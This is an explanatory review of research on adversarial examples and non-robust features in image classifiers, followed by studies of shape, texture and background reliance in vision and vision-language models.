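If fragile patterns in the data cause the sensitivity, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list these patterns and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's second-to-last layer produced nearly the same activations for it as for x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. The starting image is unrelated to that label, so in principle only the features that the adversarially trained network uses still predict it.

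They trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter.

| Training | Clean images | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
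| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made the network considerably more robust, so its fragility cannot come entirely from its design or the training method. But at the larger limit, training on robustified images produced less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training did. Part of this shortfall comes from the mismatch between training and test images. At a limit of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on robustified test images, compared with about 48% on the original test images.

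The control's pictures mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. Even so, a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The second construction isolates the faint patterns more directly:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original data.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
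3. Perturb the image slightly until the network classifies it as t. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Label the perturbed image t, so that a picture that plainly shows a dog might carry the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues tried both random target labels and fixed ones, where every image of a class gets the label of the next class in the list. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

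| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. Unless the test images were rebalanced, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%.

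The fixed-target result is lower, but it is stronger evidence that the network learned the faint patterns. With random targets, visible features such as ears and wheels are unrelated to the labels, so they neither help nor hurt much. With fixed targets, visible features do predict the training labels, because every dog-shaped picture has the same wrong label. A network that learned shapes from this set would therefore mislabel ordinary dogs. The CIFAR-10 network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible content.

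Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed-target test with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, which hardly uses such patterns. The new network gave the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. It learned from the visible content of the images when the perturbations contained few of these patterns.

### Transfer and a solvable case

Under this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that rewrites those patterns fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the set, judged by their accuracy on ordinary test images, were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often when the designs were trained ordinarily instead.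 Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern held whether the researchers counted any wrong answer or only the attacker's chosen one.

They also analysed a simple case that can be solved exactly, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best classifier weights each direction by the distance of the class averages from zero divided by the variance. Suppose the averages are ±1 in one direction, with variance 1, and ±0.1 in another, with variance 0.01. Both directions predict the class equally well, but their weights are 1 and 10. A typical point in the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and a perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce that to zero, the boundary between the classes. A classifier that used only the first direction would need a perturbation of length 1.

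The classifier is fragile because it measures a change against the natural variation in each direction, while the attacker's limit treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, their measure of vulnerability is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction. Adversarial training in effect adds artificial variance in every direction, which most reduces the weight of narrow directions, those in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin also described boundaries that tilt along narrow directions, but they attributed the tilt to overfitting, whereas the narrow direction here truly predicts the class.

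### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published comments on these experiments, with replies. One concern was that the perturbations might carry faint traces of visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can change it by at most 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is 0 before the perturbation and 0.1 afterwards, because each picture moves slightly towards its new label. A network can learn from such a weak but consistent signal. If instead every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement is −1 before the perturbation and −0.9 afterwards, so a network that relied on this feature would still learn to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

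Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak on CIFAR-10 using ten simple features, each a weighted sum of pixels that is provably stable under small perturbations. A classifier restricted to these features scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Chance is 10%. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of it than Goh's comparison suggests. The true leak may be larger still, because a deep network can use features that are not simple sums. Goh found no leak in the fixed-target set and accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy from training on that set.

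Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), showed that the definition of a useful non-robust feature includes a good visible feature with a fragile but meaningless term added. An example is an ear detector plus a huge multiple of some pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs. The sum predicts the label on ordinary images and fails under attack, so it meets the definition, although only its robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this but argued that such features cannot explain the fixed-target result, because the perturbation would flip only the meaningless term and the new network would associate the ears with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition covers.

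Eric Wallace suggested instead that the second network was simply copying the first through its labels, and showed that networks can also learn from ordinary pictures that an imperfect network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks of different designs cannot copy each other's weights, and that copying features is what they had proposed. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network can learn from this that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

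### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such predictive pattern. The standard gradient search changes a picture in every way that moves the attacked network towards the target class, including ways that also affect other networks. For example, it may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer when the target class is "plane". Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and changed the search so that each step pushed the attacked network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

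| Perturbation (CIFAR-10) | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | Network trained on them: true labels | Network trained on them: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

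Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible content and almost nothing else. A network trained on the standard L∞ perturbations gave the shifted label more often than the true one. This also weakens Ilyas's conclusion that networks prefer faint patterns to visible ones, because the preference depends on how the perturbations are made.

Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile patterns in the data. The pictures were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training pictures, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, its output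 had to change very sharply between neighbouring pictures, which is also why label noise matters in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial perturbations to useful features. They claimed that fixing a network's accidental flaws would not make it robust, because attacks could still exploit features that really do predict the label. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view of transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. Both sides agreed that some perturbations exploit useful features and others exploit accidental flaws, but neither had a measure of how common each kind is.

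### Learning without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether patterns that help only one kind of training should be called useful. They argued that truly informative features should also help networks that learn without labels, and they tried three ways of training such networks. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. After training each network on CIFAR-10 datasets built like those of Ilyas and colleagues, they fitted a simple linear classifier to its activations and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original pictures.

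In the worst case across these three methods and ordinary labelled training, the ratio was 0.791 for the robustified pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. The dependence was reversed for patterns taken from a contrastive network, where a contrastive learner trained on them reached 60.0% but training with labels reached only 18.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

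However, their main test used pictures like those in Ilyas's control, not the relabelled sets. Each of these pictures mostly shows a random starting image unrelated to its label. Nothing would lead a method that uses no labels to single out the faint pattern from the rest of the picture, so we should expect a low score even if the pattern predicts the label very well. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as agreement with the label, so the patterns are still useful by their definition. Li's group did show that the faint patterns a network learns depend on its training task, which limits how far shared features can explain transfer.

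The poor transfer between methods also depends partly on how one runs the attack. Perturbations built to disrupt contrastive learning lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues simplified the attack so that it only pushed apart the activations for the original and perturbed pictures, accuracy fell to 33.2%. A direct attack on the classification reduced it further, to 0.8%.

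Li's group also used AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches, to test a network trained on the robustified pictures. Its robust accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 limit of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, and 12.4% at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Networks that learned from the robustified pictures without labels did much worse.

### Small parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to something alien like camera noise or compression artefacts. A small perturbation can easily alter such a piece, which looks meaningless on its own but belongs to a larger pattern that is stable and recognisable.

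To test this, Springer and colleagues trained a network on a random-target set, which should have taught it only non-robust features, and tested it on robustified pictures, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network would score at chance level. On CIFAR-10 it scored 21% to 23% on pictures made with adversarially trained networks, about twice chance. Leakage of visible features could produce the same result, so they repeated the test with a network trained on fixed targets, which scored only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the same control scored 22% to 24%.

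The evidence for the shared patterns is therefore weak on CIFAR-10 and clearer on ImageNet. The control probably underestimates the overlap, because any visible features the network learned from fixed targets would push its score below chance. Neither figure measures the share of non-robust features that are pieces of visible ones.

Springer and colleagues also found that robust features are more alike across networks than fragile ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 79.9% of the pictures built from the features of a very slightly robust network (trained with an L2 limit of 1/16), but only 58.3% of those built from another ordinary network's features. Perturbations made for the slightly robust network also transferred better, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Ilyas's explanation of transfer therefore needs some adjustment. Networks share only some of their fragile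 features, and perturbations that target more robust features fool more networks.

### Evidence from 2026

Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10 or parts of ImageNet. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. They reached 59.2% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on the X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Because the experiment used only random targets, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

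They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on faint patterns. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded versions of the same slides. The faint patterns seem to predict the diagnosis only when the images come from the same source as the training images and are in the same condition.

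Useful non-robust features may not be universal. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024), three small networks learned to tell drones from everything else. For one of them, training on the relabelled pictures taught nothing that worked even on other pictures made the same way. But fooling these networks reliably took changes of 0.25 per pixel, eight times the usual limit of 8/255, so the result is only weak evidence about faint patterns.

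The Distill debate left open how many successful perturbations exploit real features and how many do not. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call the second kind "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output for the original and perturbed pictures. They divided the difference by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation shifts the copies' output as much as a real change of class typically does, and a score near 0 means that it fooled only the attacked network.

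| L∞ limit | Ordinary training: successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 | Sharpness-aware training: successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs were thus common among the smallest perturbations for CIFAR-10 and almost absent at the usual limit. This fits Szegedy's finding that the smallest perturbations transferred least.

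The score is less reliable when the limit on perturbation size is small. A tiny perturbation that succeeds may only just push a borderline picture across one network's boundary, so it would hardly affect the other networks even if it acted on a shared feature. A fragile pattern that only one network happened to learn would also count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

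Even so, two further findings suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford's group applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to perturbed pictures. Pictures with standard perturbations, limited to 16/255, kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those with perturbations of Nakkiran's type kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually reverted to the correct one. Sharpness-aware training, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, also reduced the share of bugs at the same limits, but it left the average size of the perturbation needed to alter shared features at 0.013 per pixel. Adversarial training raised that size to 0.051.

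Crawford and colleagues also repeated the original experiments, reaching 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, and examined why robustified pictures give so little protection. At 8/255, their network trained on such pictures had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Few of the successful perturbations were bugs. When they used this network as the filter for a new robustified set, the pictures looked like those from an ordinary network. They concluded that ordinary training had again found fragile patterns in the robustified pictures. This would be expected if fragile features are often parts of robust ones, as Springer's group proposed, since a picture that shows a whole dog also shows the texture of its nose.

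### The features that adversarial training drops

Elimadi connected non-robust features with superposition in a toy network of the kind that Gorton and Lewis used, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6. The other seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2, and represented non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features.

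Superposition fell because fewer features were left to store. The dropped features also had more harmful overlaps with the others, while the remaining ones tended to form opposite pairs.

However, the design made this outcome likely. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for these data. That is about five times the full strength of a weak feature, so the attack could wipe out any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.04, compared with 36 for a strong feature. And "non-robust" here means only "faint". In Ilyas's sense, a non-robust feature predicts a label and points to the wrong one under attack, but the toy network has no such features because its task has no labels.

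The result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but each can be true without the other. The checkerboard in the cat and dog pictures would be fragile even in a network with a separate dimension for every feature, and overlap between features can also make a network's reading of a strong feature fragile. If the proposed link holds in real image networks, adversarial training should reduce the number of features they store. Bereska and colleagues' autoencoder estimates of that number fell in some settings and rose in others.

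## Shape, texture and background in image recognition

Networks and people use faint patterns differently, and they also give different weight to plainly visible cues, such as an object's outline, its surface and the scene behind it. To measure this, researchers make pictures in which these cues conflict or one is missing.

### The cue-conflict test

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a 2018 paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one class and the surface texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. A texture picture might show only elephant skin or, for manufactured things, many bottles side by side. Four standard ImageNet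 networks classified all of these source pictures correctly.

The group then combined the two sets by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match the layout of one picture and the overall surface statistics of another. The best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The group made 1,280 of these images and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

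Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network assigns 200 images to the shape's class, 600 to the texture's class and 400 to other classes, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. The last 400 images don't affect the score.

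People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### Short edges and small patches

Baker, Lu and colleagues reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that the networks they tested could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but recognised some solid silhouettes. When they disrupted the silhouettes' overall shape but kept the local contours, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed only the local contours, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. So these networks did use shape, but mainly as short stretches of edge.

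Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify ImageNet pictures using only small pieces of them. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose units each respond to a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet adds up the evidence for each class from all the squares without using their positions, so it cannot distinguish a face from a jumble of eyes and noses. Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which they replaced the texture of each picture with the style of a random painting. They tested each network on the dataset it was trained on. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes out of 1,000.

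| Network | Largest region a unit can see | ImageNet, top-5 | Stylized-ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Squares of 9 × 9 pixels are too small to show most objects or even their parts, yet a network that uses only these squares can reach 70% accuracy on ImageNet. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of a picture to each other. This may plausibly explain why training would produce a preference for texture, but it does not show that ordinary networks work like BagNets.

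### Objections to the images and the response screen

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of how the cue-conflict test works:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. A "chair texture" made of many chairs also carries colours and recognisable pieces of chair outline, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to shape.
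- Style transfer covers the whole image, background included. The texture's class therefore occupies more of the picture than the object does, which matters for networks that pool evidence over all positions.
- The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have steered unsure participants towards shape.

In a control experiment, Geirhos's group cut textures out along the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white, so that the texture filled only the object. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. The extra texture in the background may therefore have contributed to the low scores. The group still had good reason to use style transfer, because networks might do badly on plain silhouettes and line drawings only because such pictures look so unlike the photographs they trained on.

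It is also unclear whether people can recognise both cues in these images. For *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on which texture an image contains, their high shape bias partly reflects how hard the texture is to recognise.

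Kim's group also objected to limiting the possible answers to 16 categories. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape's class for 4% of the images on average and the texture's class for 21%. Limiting the choice to 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched shape with 1,000 classes, and 40% did with 16 categories, so the scoring rule alone can change the result considerably.

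### Preference, reliance and possession

Even with perfect images, a conflict test would show only which cue a network follows when two conflict. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, then picks the class with the most points. It would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2, so its shape bias would be 0%. But in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" would still win by 2 to 0 without the texture and by 3 to 0 without the shape. Because the network is just as accurate without texture, it does not rely on texture, even though it always prefers it when the cues conflict.

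Suppose a network's earlier layers compute whether the shape fits, but shape has no influence on its answers. Neither a conflict test nor the removal of shape would reveal that the network represents shape. Researchers would have to examine the intermediate activations, or retrain the last layer on a task that can only be solved using shape.

Preference, reliance and possession are therefore different measurements, and a network can score high on one and low on another. Much of the apparent disagreement about texture bias comes from treating a result about one as if it applied to all three.

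### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much recognition relies on shape, texture and colour by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people each saw every photograph in only one version and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy on altered pictures as a share of the accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

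| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert's group concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and that the standard ones depend mainly on local shape, which agrees well with Baker's silhouette results. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the design alone does not determine this dependence.

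However, the comparison between cues is not quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By the group's measures, a smoothing filter nearly the same as the one tested left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have impaired recognition more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Some modern training methods cut out parts of pictures in a similar way, which could have prepared networks trained with them for the test.

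Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem that some alterations are stronger than others. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. In this sense the network relied on texture much more than people do, as Geirhos's group had claimed. But it also lost more than people did under every other alteration, so part of the gap may come from a general difficulty with unusual pictures. The choice of photographs probably favoured the networks, if anything, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence.

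The results also show that an ordinary ResNet-50 does more than add up evidence from separate patches. BagNet-33 classifies ImageNet quite well using squares slightly smaller than the pieces in the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the shuffled pieces must contain plenty of evidence. The ResNet-50 failed to use that evidence once the pieces were out of place or surrounded by false edges.

The features a network relies on also depend on its task. In the same study, ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture. The reliance on texture makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which look like textures from above.

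### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues designed a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that shows each cue on its own. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. From 300 photographs of each class, they made 6,000 images that contain either a clean shape or a clean texture. People agreed much more on these images (scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture) than on the cue-conflict images.

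The scoring also differs. A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Its average score over the shape images is its shape sensitivity, and its average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

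When Kim's group reduced the precision of ResNet weights in steps from 32 bits to 2, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On REFINED-BIAS, their sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. The shape bias presumably rose because the networks lost sensitivity to texture faster than to shape.

In a comparison of ResNet-50s trained in 32 different ways, the more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Cue-conflict scores had linked higher accuracy to a preference for texture among networks of one design with different training, but to a preference for shape among different designs with similar training.

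For a standard ResNet-50, texture made up 0.49 of the sum of the two sensitivities, compared with a texture bias of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue alone and never makes the cues compete, so the 0.49 figure does not prove that the network has no preference. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, and choosing easier textures or harder shapes would change the figure. The group judged the benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected for each training method, so the benchmark's results for those methods are not fully independent evidence.

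Relying on texture can help a network on some tasks. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary network with a version that favours shape because its filters sample pixels spaced further apart. They retrained only the last layer for each task. The shape-favouring version was more accurate on sketches (by 3.1 percentage points) and silhouettes (by 2.1 points), but its accuracy on dog breeds was 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary network. Breeds often differ in the texture of their coats, but this may explain only part of the gap, because widely spaced filters may also miss small differences in the shape of an ear or muzzle.

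### The same pieces, different objects

None of these tests fully isolates whole-shape recognition, because even a silhouette contains small stretches of edge that can help identify the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, avoided this problem by making two different objects from the same pieces. They used an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. At each step, it refined the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements, for example towards a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. The finished pictures contain identical pieces, so a person or model can tell them apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

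A pair counts as correct only if the network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right, or about 1.2%. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, which is consistent with a test of 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories. A difference of a few percentage points is therefore only two or three pairs.

Across 86 networks, scores ranged from near chance to almost the human level. The three BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5% of pairs, so the joins between pieces probably don't reveal the answer. ResNet-50 solved 16.7%. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different scores. The one trained on ImageNet labels (76.4% accurate) solved 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, trained on pictures and captions (75.0% accurate), solved 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned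 from pictures without labels, solved 61.1%.

The correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the anagram score, so a network can evidently lose its bias toward texture without getting much better at recognising whole shapes.

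Doshi's group also restricted DINOv2 one layer at a time so that each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the anagram score. Blocking information from nearby patches instead of distant ones made little difference. The transformer trained on labels, which already had a low score, depended less on distant patches.

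A second analysis compared the activations for different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, one of the best networks, two pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations, whatever they showed. By the last layers, two wolves made of different pieces had more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, the pieces affected similarity more than the object did, even in the last layer.

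The anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, which may put networks trained only on ImageNet photographs at a disadvantage. DINOv2 and the caption-trained networks learned from much larger and more varied collections, so part of their lead could come from familiarity with such pictures. Familiarity is less likely to explain the whole lead, because the comparison of activations shows that the networks also differ in how they treat arrangement.

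### Vision-language models

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model, so people can ask it questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to models from about 2023 and 2024. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias was between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50's but far below the human 96%. Many of them used the same CLIP network as their image encoder. Its shape bias was about 60%, and most of the models tested scored higher.

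Changing the wording of the prompt also moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. When Geirhos's group told human participants to ignore the shape and choose the texture, their shape bias fell too, but only from 96% to about 70%. A model's shape bias therefore depends on the question as well as the model, and it does not set a limit on what the model can recognize.

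*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can recognize something in a picture when no single part reveals it. It uses 12 kinds of picture, including animals drawn in keyboard characters, animals reduced to sparse black and white fragments, and words hidden in the layout of a landscape. Eleven models identified the intended target 18.7% of the time on average, and the best managed 29.7%. Seven people scored 66.4% on a sample of the pictures. The models could usually recognize animals in ordinary photographs, where they averaged 78.4%.

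The size of this gap depends partly on how the group built the test. They discarded pictures whose target people could not recognise, but did not filter the pictures in a similar way for the models. Some tasks also require knowledge of Chinese idioms or well-known faces. Because the question was open-ended, a model that correctly described the landscape got no credit. For the hidden words, at least, some failures may occur because the model reports the other valid interpretation, not because it cannot detect the word.

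*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) used maze-like patterns that have no hidden meanings and differ only in topology, which depends on how the whole pattern is connected. On the easiest level, seven models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were correct between 12% and 33% of the time. Always choosing the same one of the three categories that occurred would have scored 33%. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the result mainly shows that strong performance on everyday pictures in 2025 did not guarantee that a model could recognize global structure.

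### Backgrounds and unusual places

The scene around an object is another visible cue. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave examples of networks that recognised cows in pastures but missed them on beaches. Their main experiments used pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, which always record the same background. Networks trained at some locations made many more errors at new ones, even though the animals were the same species.

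Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect more directly in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They separated objects from backgrounds in pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes and recombined them. Networks could often identify the class from the background alone. By choosing the most misleading background for each object, the researchers could make a network misclassify up to about 88% of the objects it otherwise got right. Like robust accuracy, that figure describes the worst case, and random backgrounds caused far fewer errors. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

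For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects in unexpected rooms, at odd angles and from unusual viewpoints. The accuracy of ImageNet networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. The position of the object and the viewpoint changed along with the room, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to background.

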